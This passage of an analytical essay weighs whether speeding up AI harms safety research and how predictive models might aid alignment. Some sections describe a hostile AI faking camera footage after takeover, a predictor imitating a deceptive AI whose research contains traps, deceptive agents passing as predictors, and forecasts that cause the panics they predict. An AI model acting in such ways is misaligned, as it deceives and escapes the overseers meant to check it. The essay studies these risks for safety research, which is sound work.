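Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argued in 2022 that even the years long before AGI arrives are valuable for safety research. Adding people speeds up parallel research, but not serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. In his illustration, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of these into pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish just in time. If someone's work brings AGI forward by two years, they don't finish, even if that work also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel research.

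Soares thinks the hardest parts of alignment research have to be done in sequence, whereas capabilities researchers can do much of their work in parallel. His comparisons include general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which took years of rethinking basic concepts. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with half-finished concepts before anyone can replace them with better ones.

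Christiano disagreed, writing in the comments on Conjecture's post that Soares "doesn't really present any evidence or argument" for the difference. The illustration isn't evidence for it, because its result depends on the 25 years Soares chose. If the longest piece took 20 years, losing two of the 26 years would do no harm. Other critics noted that Soares drew his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering often speeds up when more people work on it, as in wartime. His defenders answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle.

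AI progress has since weakened the claim somewhat. AI systems inside OpenAI have solved a series of long-open mathematical problems, which suggests that AI can shorten some work that seemed to need years of human thought. If each step takes a tenth of the time, 25 years of serial work takes two and a half. But mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and Soares's main worry is that alignment researchers don't yet have the right concepts to state theirs.

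### Overhangs

Faster progress now may mean slower progress later, because it reduces the overhang of computing power that developers could use but haven't yet. Suppose the computing power that developers can buy doubles every year, but they stop enlarging their models for three years. When they start again, they can jump to eight times the computing power, and may make three years' worth of progress within months. Dangerous AI arrives later than it would have without the pause, but researchers get much less time with the models that come just before it.

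OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains in 2026 may be a small example, if gw is right that they came from a two-year backlog of research.

In 2022, Kaj Sotala's *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* extended this reasoning to capabilities research in general. Sotala had given up AI strategy research partly because so much depended on what AGI would turn out to be like. Language models had since given safety researchers something concrete to study. For example, InstructGPT made up confident answers when it lacked the relevant information, a simple case of something like deception. If deep learning had arrived later and then advanced faster, researchers would have had less time to learn from such cases.

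Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that this works only if more capabilities research now leads to "more gradual development" of AGI. Otherwise, that research has the same effect as putting every safety researcher to sleep for several years. They would still do their last-stage work after waking, but they would lose the work they could have done in the meantime. Byrnes thought the world probably already had enough hardware for superhuman AI and lacked only the algorithms. If so, finding them sooner would bring the danger closer without lengthening the last stage.

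Another participant in that discussion asked which of two futures would be better: ten years of safety work, with the right kind of AI to study only in the last two, or six years with the right kind of AI throughout. If a year with the right kind of AI is worth v ordinary years, the comparison is

8 + 2v against 6v

The two are equal when v is 2. If v is higher, the shorter future is better.

Conjecture objected that removing an overhang can't be clearly distinguished from discovering new capabilities, because drawing more out of an existing model makes AI more capable. It added that nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which models. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, answered that Christiano had never denied this. Christiano had argued that new capabilities have a benefit as well as a downside, because they reduce the overhang. Shah said Conjecture still had to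 show that the downside was larger.

According to a commenter who worked at OpenAI, removing an overhang is clearly good when somebody would almost certainly remove it anyway, and when removing it neither attracts investment nor gives researchers ideas they would not otherwise have had. The commenter imagined a button that immediately delivers half of the remaining progress to AGI, then halts progress for half of the remaining time. AGI would arrive on the same date, but safety researchers would have better models to study during the halt. At the other extreme, if the overhang is the only thing keeping the world from AGI, removing it just brings AGI sooner.

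Christiano also distinguished between causes of delay. If progress is slow only because nobody has thought of an obvious trick such as chain-of-thought prompting, somebody can end the delay in weeks. A chip shortage takes years to fix because companies have to build factories. Hiding an easy idea is therefore an unreliable way to gain time, and progress may catch up suddenly at the worst moment.

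### Christiano's break-even example

In the discussion of Conjecture's post, Christiano gave an example of how the harms and benefits could balance. In it, work today makes AI look a year more advanced but brings dangerous AI only half a year closer, because chips and trained researchers are still in short supply. People lose a year of the early period but gain half a year in the later one. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the two effects cancel out.

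With r as the share of the lost year that people regain later, and v as the value of a later year compared with a year now, the net effect, measured in present years, is

net effect = r × v − 1

| Share regained (r) | Relative value of later years (v) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | any | −1 |

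Acceleration is harmful on balance when r × v is less than 1. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that people would regain half a year. He also thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he expected the average difference to be smaller. If he had used a factor of ten in his example, regaining little more than a month would have been enough to break even.

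Neither number was measured, and there is weak evidence that r is close to zero, as it would be if early advances don't slow later progress. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reported that its data showed no effect of a large advance on the later proportional rate of progress. The work was unpublished, the dataset was small and the researchers had done no rigorous statistics.

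Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably changed from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, so he did not conclude that people should speed AI up. He suggested that if developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower, giving people longer to respond to the danger. Conjecture replied that it broadly agreed but would put the change at about GPT-2. Christiano added that he might later decide he had been wrong, because safety work in 2023 might turn out to have mattered so little that faster progress that year was good.

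His formula also implies that acceleration becomes harder to justify as the danger approaches. Almost any later year would have been more useful to safety researchers than 2010. When the dangerous period is close, v is near 1, and people break even only if they regain the whole lost year, which would happen only if the work didn't bring dangerous AI forward at all.

### Why a small early gain stays small

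As the previous section explained, a one-off gain on an exponential curve brings every later level forward by the same fixed time, whatever Conjecture's graph seems to show. Shah's version of the reasoning starts from the assumption behind the graph, that capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt)

Now suppose somebody makes a discovery worth exactly one year of everybody's progress. Capability immediately rises by a factor of e^k, and from then on

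C(t) = C₀ × e^k × e^(kt) = C₀ × e^(k(t+1))

This curve is the original moved one year to the left, so AI reaches a catastrophic level one year sooner. Another commenter noticed that by the time the higher curve on the graph reached AGI, the "small" increase had made it about twice as high as the other.

Conjecture replied that it had meant the graph only as an aid to intuition, and offered another example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and this compounds at 20 per cent a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. The sum would be about $12.4 billion, but the rest of the investment would have grown too. If the total was $100 billion at the start and grew at the same rate, the extra money would still add 2 per cent to it after ten years. Investment would reach every later level about 40 days sooner.

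As long as the speed of progress depends only on the level AI has reached, the claim also fails if progress is faster than exponential, a case in which one commenter suggested it might hold. A discovery that moves AI forward by a year puts developers where they would have been a year later, so everything that follows happens a year sooner. Faster-than-exponential growth does change how much time an improvement of a given size saves. If capability takes a year to rise by 10 per cent now but will later take only a month, a discovery that adds 10 per cent saves a year if made now but only a month if made then.

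### Feedback through investment

The effect of a small push grows only if the push changes something besides the level of capability. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, and a discovery worth one month of progress also impresses investors, so that all later progress runs 5 per cent faster. The remaining 59 months of progress then take about 56, and dangerous AI arrives nearly four months early. If it had been ten years away, it would arrive nearly seven months early. In this case Conjecture is right that early pushes matter more, because the faster rate lasts longer.

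In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that the launch of ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes this an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, but guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted a single year. Counting other effects as well, he estimated that the launch brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

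Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and that the launch might have greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. He worried even more that extra competitors would make regulation harder, which could raise the risk without changing when AGI arrives. These were quick guesses by two people in early 2023, but even the highest is under four months, and Habryka called the product by far the most successful in AI to date. Few pieces of safety research could have affected investment as much.

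### How delay could raise the risk

A delay can also raise the risk if it changes who builds dangerous AI. Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge partly because its competitors were not slowing down. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

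The argument depends on how much the developers differ. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer builds dangerous AI first and 15 per cent if a careless one does, and that both figures fall by two percentage points for each year of delay. If the careful developer drops out and the careless one builds it six months later, the risk rises to 14 per cent even though AI arrives later. But if the rival is nearly as careful, with a risk of 10.5 per cent, the same delay brings the risk down to 9.5 per cent. If both developers wait a year, the careful one's risk falls to 8 per cent.

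Anthropic is judging its own carefulness here, and it benefits commercially from continuing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safety measures or even pause. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agreed that the old policy was unworkable, but thought Anthropic should stop scaling anyway and campaign for everyone to pause. The company's argument gives no reason to oppose that wider pause.

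A joint pause has its own dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, lists more than a dozen. Governments might exempt military projects, which are more secret and more concerned with destructive uses. Some countries might cheat. The body that enforced the pause might become oppressive, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept one when it was needed. Bostrom is more favourable to a leading developer pausing alone and using up its lead, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leader is only a few months ahead.

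Bostrom was writing partly in response to Soares and Yudkowsky, who called in a 2025 book for governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Most of the dangers on his list are worth accepting for people who expect superintelligence to kill nearly everybody, but may not be for people who think that danger is small. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose put the existential risk from a failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent if governments succeeded in enforcing a worldwide pause.

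David Manheim, who favours international limits on AI, replied that a treaty with inspections would not require a world government. He pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has mostly contained nuclear weapons, and to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He also complained that Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made, a pause that ended with no limits in place. Under Manheim's plan, governments would allow a powerful system only once its developers had shown it to be safe. This would greatly reduce the danger of a sudden catch-up, though governments would have to keep the limits in place for as long as necessary.

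Belrose also argued that safety research made little progress before GPT-3 because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and that a pause would bring back those conditions. This is a better argument for having built the early language models than for building stronger ones now. Researchers could still experiment on existing models during a pause, and a commenter on Sotala's post said in 2022 that there was plenty of safety work to do with the language models of the time.

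### A month now against a month later

Bostrom's paper also contains the most detailed recent case that time for safety research is worth more late than early. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, then a "safety windfall" of faster progress when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. The fastest progress would last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress before the research slowed. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of his model, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years after AGI exists but before deploying it fully. In some, it's also worth reaching AGI sooner.

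Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk, describes Bostrom's recommendation to hurry as accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). But the recommendation comes largely from Bostrom's choice to consider only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and leave future generations for later work. In his simplest model, waiting always makes the AI safer, and it stops being worthwhile only because too many people die in the meantime.

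The difference is large. Suppose launching AGI now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, which safety research reduces by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula recommends waiting about eight months and launching while the risk is still nearly 19 per cent. Someone who cared only about existential risk would instead choose the waiting time t, in years, that maximised

chance of survival = e^(−st) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t)

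where s is the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a successful AGI would remove that risk. If s is 0.1 per cent, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. If s is 1 per cent, the best wait is about 8 years. So Bostrom's paper doesn't contradict the premise that earlier arrival raises existential risk. To do that, somebody would have to show that the other risks are very high or that safety research has almost stopped making progress.

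The idea of a windfall doesn't depend on whose lives Bostrom counts, and AI-assisted research makes it more plausible. If AI makes safety researchers three times as productive, a month of delay at that point gains as much as three months would today. But AI also speeds up capabilities research. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth in one year, and METR thought the company had probably reached about that rate on well-specified tasks. At double the rate, the last year's worth of progress before dangerous AI would take only six months. In that time, safety researchers could do 18 months' worth of work at today's pace if AI made them three times as productive, but less than eight months' worth if it made them only 1.3 times as productive.

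Capabilities research may well benefit more from AI's help than safety research does, because researchers can easily check whether a new method lowers a model's loss but often have no comparable way to check whether a model is hiding its goals. Outsiders also can't tell how AI companies divide that help between the two.

The value of time late in AI development also depends on whether developers use it. In a 2023 debate with Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 per cent of total investment. He expected safety concerns to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. Alfour expected alignment to receive only 1 to 5 per cent, and doubted that researchers could easily turn money and time into progress. The voluntary delays of 2026 have been closer to what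 Alfour expected, since Anthropic's longest was six weeks.

Speeding up AI in late 2026 is different from doing so in 2010 or even 2020, because safety researchers now have capable agents to study and AI already does some of the work. If dangerous AI is two years away, the acceleration probably shortens the period that Christiano considered most valuable, and people are unlikely to recover much of the lost time. If it is fifteen years away, researchers might still learn enough from better models to make up for some of that time.

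## What predictive models could do to lower the risk

A predictor that sped up AI would be justified only if it did more for safety than people could have done in the time lost to the speed-up. Hudson is confident that superhuman predictors could lower existential risk drastically and permanently, provided researchers first learn to use them safely. He and others have proposed using them to write safety research, to test plans, to warn of disasters and to help train other AI systems.

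### Writing safety research by prediction

A model that accurately predicts what a good alignment researcher would write has in effect done the researcher's work. An early version of the plan appears in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, by james.lucassen and evhub (2022), the forum names of James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger. It has four steps:

1. Developers write documents that would exist if alignment research had gone unusually well, such as news reports of governments agreeing to make it a priority.
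2. They put these documents at the start of a prompt.
3. They end the prompt with the title of the paper they want, for example *Overview of Alignment Research 2020–2030*.
4. The model predicts the rest of the paper, and researchers in the real world check it and use it.

The predicted researchers only have to write down a solution, not persuade anyone to adopt it. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore see some use in predicting worlds that nobody would want to live in. For instance, a nuclear war might stop AI development but leave a few alignment researchers alive to continue their work. However, the model produces only text, so a good treaty signed in the predicted world would not take effect in the real one.

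A weaker predictor could still help by imitating one researcher who is well rested and in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think that many days of such work could be very useful for designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code. They don't claim to know how to go much beyond this. Their methods for keeping a predictor safe work only up to the level of capability that people could eventually reach without AI's help.

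### Testing plans and policies

Hudson also suggests that people propose plans, use a predictor to forecast the results, and then judge those results themselves. A government could compare several AI laws this way, or a company could compare ways of persuading its rivals to slow down. The predictor would only need to forecast better than people do, which is much easier than predicting years of scientific progress.

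If AGI is close, Hubinger and colleagues would trust only forecasts of a few days to a week, because a longer one might cover a period when a hostile AI controls what cameras record. They also warn that the most persuasive argument a predictor finds may be false, so users should make sure a claim is true before they use the model to spread it.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. A bank might have a 2 per cent chance of failing if a famous predictor publishes a figure of 2 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance if it publishes 99 per cent, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected log loss is about 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because the second outcome is more certain. If developers train a model on what happens after it publishes its forecasts, they reward it for causing the panic.

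Hudson has worked on this problem since the 2023 paper. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the central bank guaranteeing deposits or doing nothing. Another is to train two predictors against each other and reward each one by

reward = own score − the other's score

If both predictors make the same forecast, each gets zero whether or not the bank fails, so neither gains from making the world more predictable. This works best when the two predictors are almost equally good, and Hudson has said he does not know how close they need to be.

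### Why a forecast of ruin is easier to trust

Before releasing a new AGI, developers could use a predictive model to forecast what cameras around the world would record afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues would never trust a forecast that everything will look fine, because an AI that had taken over could fake the footage. They would probably trust a forecast of disaster, because a safe AI would have no reason to fake one.

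For example, imagine 100 planned systems, of which 60 are safe and 40 would take over. Thirty of those 40 would fake the footage afterwards, and 10 would not. A perfect predictor of footage would show a good future for 90 systems, a third of them dangerous. It would show ruin for the other 10, all of them dangerous. The test would therefore catch only a quarter of the dangerous systems, but developers could act on every warning.

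Real warnings would be less reliable because the predictor might make mistakes, or the ruin it forecasts might come from a war that would have happened anyway. Developers would therefore also need a forecast in which they don't release the system. Hubinger and colleagues expect the test to work mainly on AGIs only slightly more intelligent than people, and are unsure how many dangerous systems it would detect. Bengio's team wants Scientist AI to check an agent's individual actions in a similar way.

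### Helping to train other systems

Developers already use prediction to train AI systems, since reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a model that predicts people's preferences. Hudson expects developers to need prediction more when they train systems that are already acting in the world. If an AI system chooses one timetable for a hospital, its developers see how that timetable works but not how the alternatives would have worked. A predictor could estimate the alternatives' results, and the developers could then reward the system for choosing well.

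They could also use forecasts to penalise harmful plans before the system carries them out. But a system rewarded according to forecasts could learn to exploit the predictor's errors and blind spots, just as the four-step program could.

Hubinger and colleagues list some less direct ways a predictive model could lower the risk. It might earn its owners a great deal of money to spend on safety, or help scientists run a copy of a human brain on a computer, which could speed up alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how much some of these technologies would help.

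### How well AI forecasts in 2026

Several of these uses depend on forecasting real events, which AI systems now do about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

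For a yes-or-no question, the score is roughly 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The right-hand column below shows what each score would mean if the professionals had given that outcome a 60 per cent probability.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
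| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The summer gap is too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of about three points, so the result is compatible with either team being about six points better. The best people may still have an edge, since four professionals ranked above every individual bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

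Bots have done at least as well elsewhere. On August 20, they held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). They finished first and second, and no AI had won the cup before. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring cup.

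ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. It scores them by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best language model scored 0.101 in October 2025, while superforecasters scored 0.081. The gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

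Some of that success may come from copying market prices, which ForecastBench gives its entrants for questions that people also bet on. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores of ForecastBench's 527 entrants and found that none had clearly beaten the market price after adjusting for the number of entrants. The superforecasters hadn't either. A government comparing two new AI laws will usually have no market price to start from.

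Specialist companies have built the best of these forecasting bots from commercial language models, adding software to look up news and work through each question. The underlying models have had plenty of reinforcement learning, so the bots are not pure predictors. They show what forecasting can offer safety, but a safety group can't assume that it needs a new and stronger predictor to get those benefits.

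### What the contests leave out

Most Metaculus questions are about events a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. People who want to lower existential risk need other kinds of forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes three that researchers have hardly tested.

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens. About a year earlier, the FRI had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. FRI researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Lucassen and Hubinger's plan depends on this ability, because it needs a model to predict accurately from a situation that never happened.

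Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead somebody choosing a policy. A government considering an AI safety law might face these possibilities:

| | Probability | Chance the law passes | Serious accident without the law | Serious accident with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 70% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Alarming year | 30% | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The law halves the chance of an accident in either kind of year. But it passes mostly in alarming years, so the chance is about 20 per cent if it passes and 13 per cent if it doesn't. Someone who saw only those two figures would think the law caused accidents. The ticket-pricing program in the earlier example made the same mistake by treating a high price as a sign of fame.

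A causal forecast has to separate the effect of the law from the reasons for passing it. Alexander suggests having AI forecast every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people but feasible for software. This helps only if somebody has thought of the right factors. In the real world, nobody can see what would have happened under the other policy, so the FRI is testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

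The third gap is AI progress itself. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open mathematical questions, that year. In November Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single miss like this could be bad luck, and some experts deny that there is a general problem. But repeated errors in the same direction would be serious for anyone using a predictor to decide how much time is left.

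### The timing problem

Writing a full solution to alignment is much harder than answering these questions. A predictor that could write one could also write research on making AI more powerful, and other groups would soon have equally good predictors. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that by the time a model can produce the solution, people will have very little time left to get it.

If the nearest follower were three months behind, as the best open-weight developer was in Raschka's comparison, the leading laboratory would have three months to ask the right questions, check the answers and build a safe system. It would also have to persuade or help others to do the same. Checking could easily take most of that time, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a superhuman AI will remain safe.

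Hubinger and colleagues conclude that researchers should plan in advance how they would use such a model. They also recommend using each generation of predictors for safety research as it arrives, rather than waiting for one that can solve the whole problem. This gives researchers practice with weaker models, whose long-range forecasts are safer because hostile superintelligence is probably further away.

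The problem is less severe if useful help comes early and gradually, as it had begun to by late 2026. Even then, whether alignment gets enough of this help depends on how companies use the models.

### Acting too late or predicting a hostile AI

People who ask a predictor for too little may run out of time, but asking for too much has its own danger. james.lucassen and evhub divide the possible failures into three:

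- Timeout risk: somebody else builds dangerous AI before the safety work is ready.
- Simulation risk: the model predicts a document that a hostile AI would have written, and people trust it.
- Other downside risk: the plan does harm in some other way, for example because the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent.

Simulation risk arises because a model infers the most likely explanation for its prompt. If a prompt mentions that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, while a model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. Similarly, if a prompt describes a thousand years of brilliant and peaceful alignment research, the model may infer that a hidden AI arranged this. It would then predict the research that such an AI would publish, which might contain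 a trap for anyone who copied it.

Lucassen and Hubinger put this into a formula. Let n be the probability, according to the model, that the predicted world contains no hostile AI before anyone adds a condition. Let c be the chance that the condition would come true in a world without one. They assume that a hostile AI would always make the condition come true, which gives

chance that the prediction is genuine = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

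With n at 0.99 and c at 0.1, the chance is 0.099 ÷ 0.109, or 91 per cent. If the condition is ten times less likely (c = 0.01), the chance falls to about 50 per cent. Trying the plan in reality succeeds with probability c. If a genuine prediction always contains a working solution, asking the model is still more likely to succeed than trying the plan whenever n is greater than 1/(2 − c). For a plan with little chance of success, this threshold is just over one half.

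In their example of timeout risk, alignment research takes 35 years on average and AGI arrives in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent, alignment research finishes first in only 8 per cent of cases. A predictor could save researchers years of work, but bigger savings require less likely conditions. The table below keeps n at 0.99 and uses invented values of c to show the trade-off.

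| Years saved | Chance of the condition (c) | Research finishes in time | Prediction is genuine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction needed | 8% | not applicable | 8% |
| 5 | 30% | 24% | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 91% | 45% |
| 15 | 3% | 76% | 75% | 57% |
| 20 | 1% | 92% | 50% | 46% |

The best choice here is to save 15 years. Saving 20 greatly reduces the danger of being late, but it makes the prediction so much less trustworthy that the overall chance of success falls. If the plan also had a 10 per cent chance of doing some other harm, the highest chance of success would drop from 57 to about 51 per cent.

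Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the 2023 paper, questioned the assumption that a hostile AI would know which condition to fake. Developers could prepare ten equally good conditions and choose one at random, so the AI would guess correctly at most a tenth of the time. Lucassen replied that this probably gains nothing. If four mutually exclusive conditions each have a one-in-eight chance, choosing one at random doubles the odds of a hostile AI, but so does asking for a world in which any of the four comes true, which has a one-in-two chance. Jermyn agreed that developers should use the least specific condition that will do the job, though Lucassen wanted a proof before giving up on randomness.

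The value of n matters more than any of these refinements, and nobody knows how to measure it. It probably falls as capable AI spreads through the world that the training data describe. If n is 0.9, the table's 15-year saving would have only a 16 per cent chance of success. Asking the model to predict a long stretch of history adds to the danger, because the predicted people may build a hostile AI. Developers could raise n by removing text about AI from the training data, but this would probably make the predictor less capable.

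### A smaller model used fully

A critic commenting on Hudson's defence of the approach in 2024 doubted that conditioning would ever be the best way to get safety research out of a model. Conditioning is safer than ordinary training only if developers understand which situation the model is predicting. If they just try prompts until the answers improve, they are selecting for answers that look good, much as reinforcement learning does. A model might also infer that an AI is writing the text and start imitating a weak chatbot from its training data.

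The critic's main objection was the one about size mentioned earlier. In the critic's example, the model that could make safety research ten times faster was GPT-6, and developers who limited themselves to conditioning might not get the same help until GPT-8. They would also have to persuade everyone else to wait. (Both names were hypothetical at the time.)

Hudson mostly agreed about the language models of the time. But he expected larger models to arrive anyway, bringing problems such as faked observations and forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. He also expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to become riskier, because a more capable model is more likely to be deceptive. He said he was working on the dangers of future predictors regardless of what people used them for. If researchers overcame those dangers, they could use the predictors to lower existential risk.

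OpenAI's o3 later did better than GPT-4.5 on capability tests despite being the weaker predictor, which supports the critic's view on usefulness. But much of its lead came from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier than pretraining, so a smaller model used fully is not necessarily safer.

### Misuse and the leading laboratory's choice

A predictor can do great harm even if it never predicts a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a government could ask a predictor for weapon designs from a world where war had prevented AGI and military research had continued. Terrorists could ask about a world where a pandemic had prevented AGI, and try to recreate the disease. The owner of a powerful predictor would therefore need strong security, even if everyone working on it was responsible.

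Careless use of the model could be enough to expose someone to manipulation by a hostile AI. For example, someone on the team that built the model might ask about their future great-grandchildren, or what share prices will be when they retire. Both questions are about a time decades ahead, when a hostile AI might be writing the answers, and they could read something designed to manipulate them. Filters could block obvious requests of this kind, but the laboratory would also need everyone with access to follow the rules.

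Hudson thinks the largest risk may be that nobody uses predictors for safety. The laboratory with the strongest predictor could use it to advance capabilities, or add scaffolding and release an AGI. He noted in 2024 that most of his co-authors had moved on to other work, and he hoped the alignment teams at the major companies would at least consider the approach. By late 2026 those companies were routinely turning their predictors into agents.

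## How researchers weigh the speed-up against the safety gain

To decide whether safety work on predictors is worth its risk, a researcher has to compare a small speed-up in AI with a small gain in safety. In a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano suggested measuring both effects in months of progress, then comparing the harm from a month of speed-up with the benefit from a month of safety progress.

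### Christiano's estimate

The estimate uses three numbers:

- A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety.
- B is how much a safety researcher advances capabilities by accident, as a share of what somebody working directly on capabilities would achieve.
- C is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month.

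Suppose 10,000 people do AI research and 500 of them work on safety, so A is 5 per cent. If B is 10 per cent, those 500 advance capabilities as much as 50 capabilities researchers would. The whole field makes a month of capabilities progress each month, so the safety researchers add about 0.5 per cent of a month, or less than four hours. In the same month they make a full month of safety progress, since they are the people who make it. If C is 10, the harm equals 5 per cent of the benefit. In general,

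harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

The ratio of harm to good is the same for an average project of any size, because a team of five does a hundredth of both the harm and the good that the 500 people do.

C is greater than 1 because a lost month affects everyone who is preparing for dangerous AI, including lawmakers and security engineers. If safety research is a tenth of the useful preparation, it takes ten extra months of safety research to make up for one lost month, so C is 10. Christiano considered 10 a reasonably cautious figure for 2023. He thought C had been much lower before and would rise as more of the world responded to AI. It has probably risen since, because governments and outside evaluators now do far more to prepare.

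He put A between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on what counts as safety work, and B at about 10 per cent. With C at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit is:

| B | If A is 1% | If A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano thought many people in the safety community put B close to 1, and close to 10 for the best alignment research. He agreed that researchers should think about capabilities externalities if B were 1, and should give them heavy weight when choosing projects if B were 10. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of B, which nobody has measured.

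### Corrections to the estimate

Christiano thought most corrections to his calculation would make the harm look smaller. The calculation counts only AI research as shortening timelines, but better chips, experience with products and the training of new staff shorten them too. He guessed that research accounts for less than 30 per cent of the total. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces the range from 1–10 per cent to 0.3–3 per cent, and his own estimate was about 1 per cent.

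Safety researchers would make less progress if they gave up the 30 per cent of topics that help capabilities most, because they would crowd into the remaining topics and duplicate one another's work. Christiano guessed that giving up those topics would be at least two to four times worse than doing 30 per cent less research on every topic. By his estimates, they would lose more than 30 per cent of the benefit of their work to avoid a harm equal to about 1 per cent of the full benefit.

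But the formula assumes that safety research works. If only a tenth of it reduces the risk, the harm relative to the benefit rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. Christiano suspected that many critics really believed most of the research doesn't reduce the risk. He thought they should then argue that it is useless, which would be reason enough to stop doing it.

A × B × C counts only the speed-up, so it leaves out other ways that safety work can backfire. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developers to deploy but not safe enough to prevent a disaster. Alignment work can also make people feel safer than they are, so they take fewer precautions. Either effect could raise the risk without advancing capabilities.

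### The safety community's record

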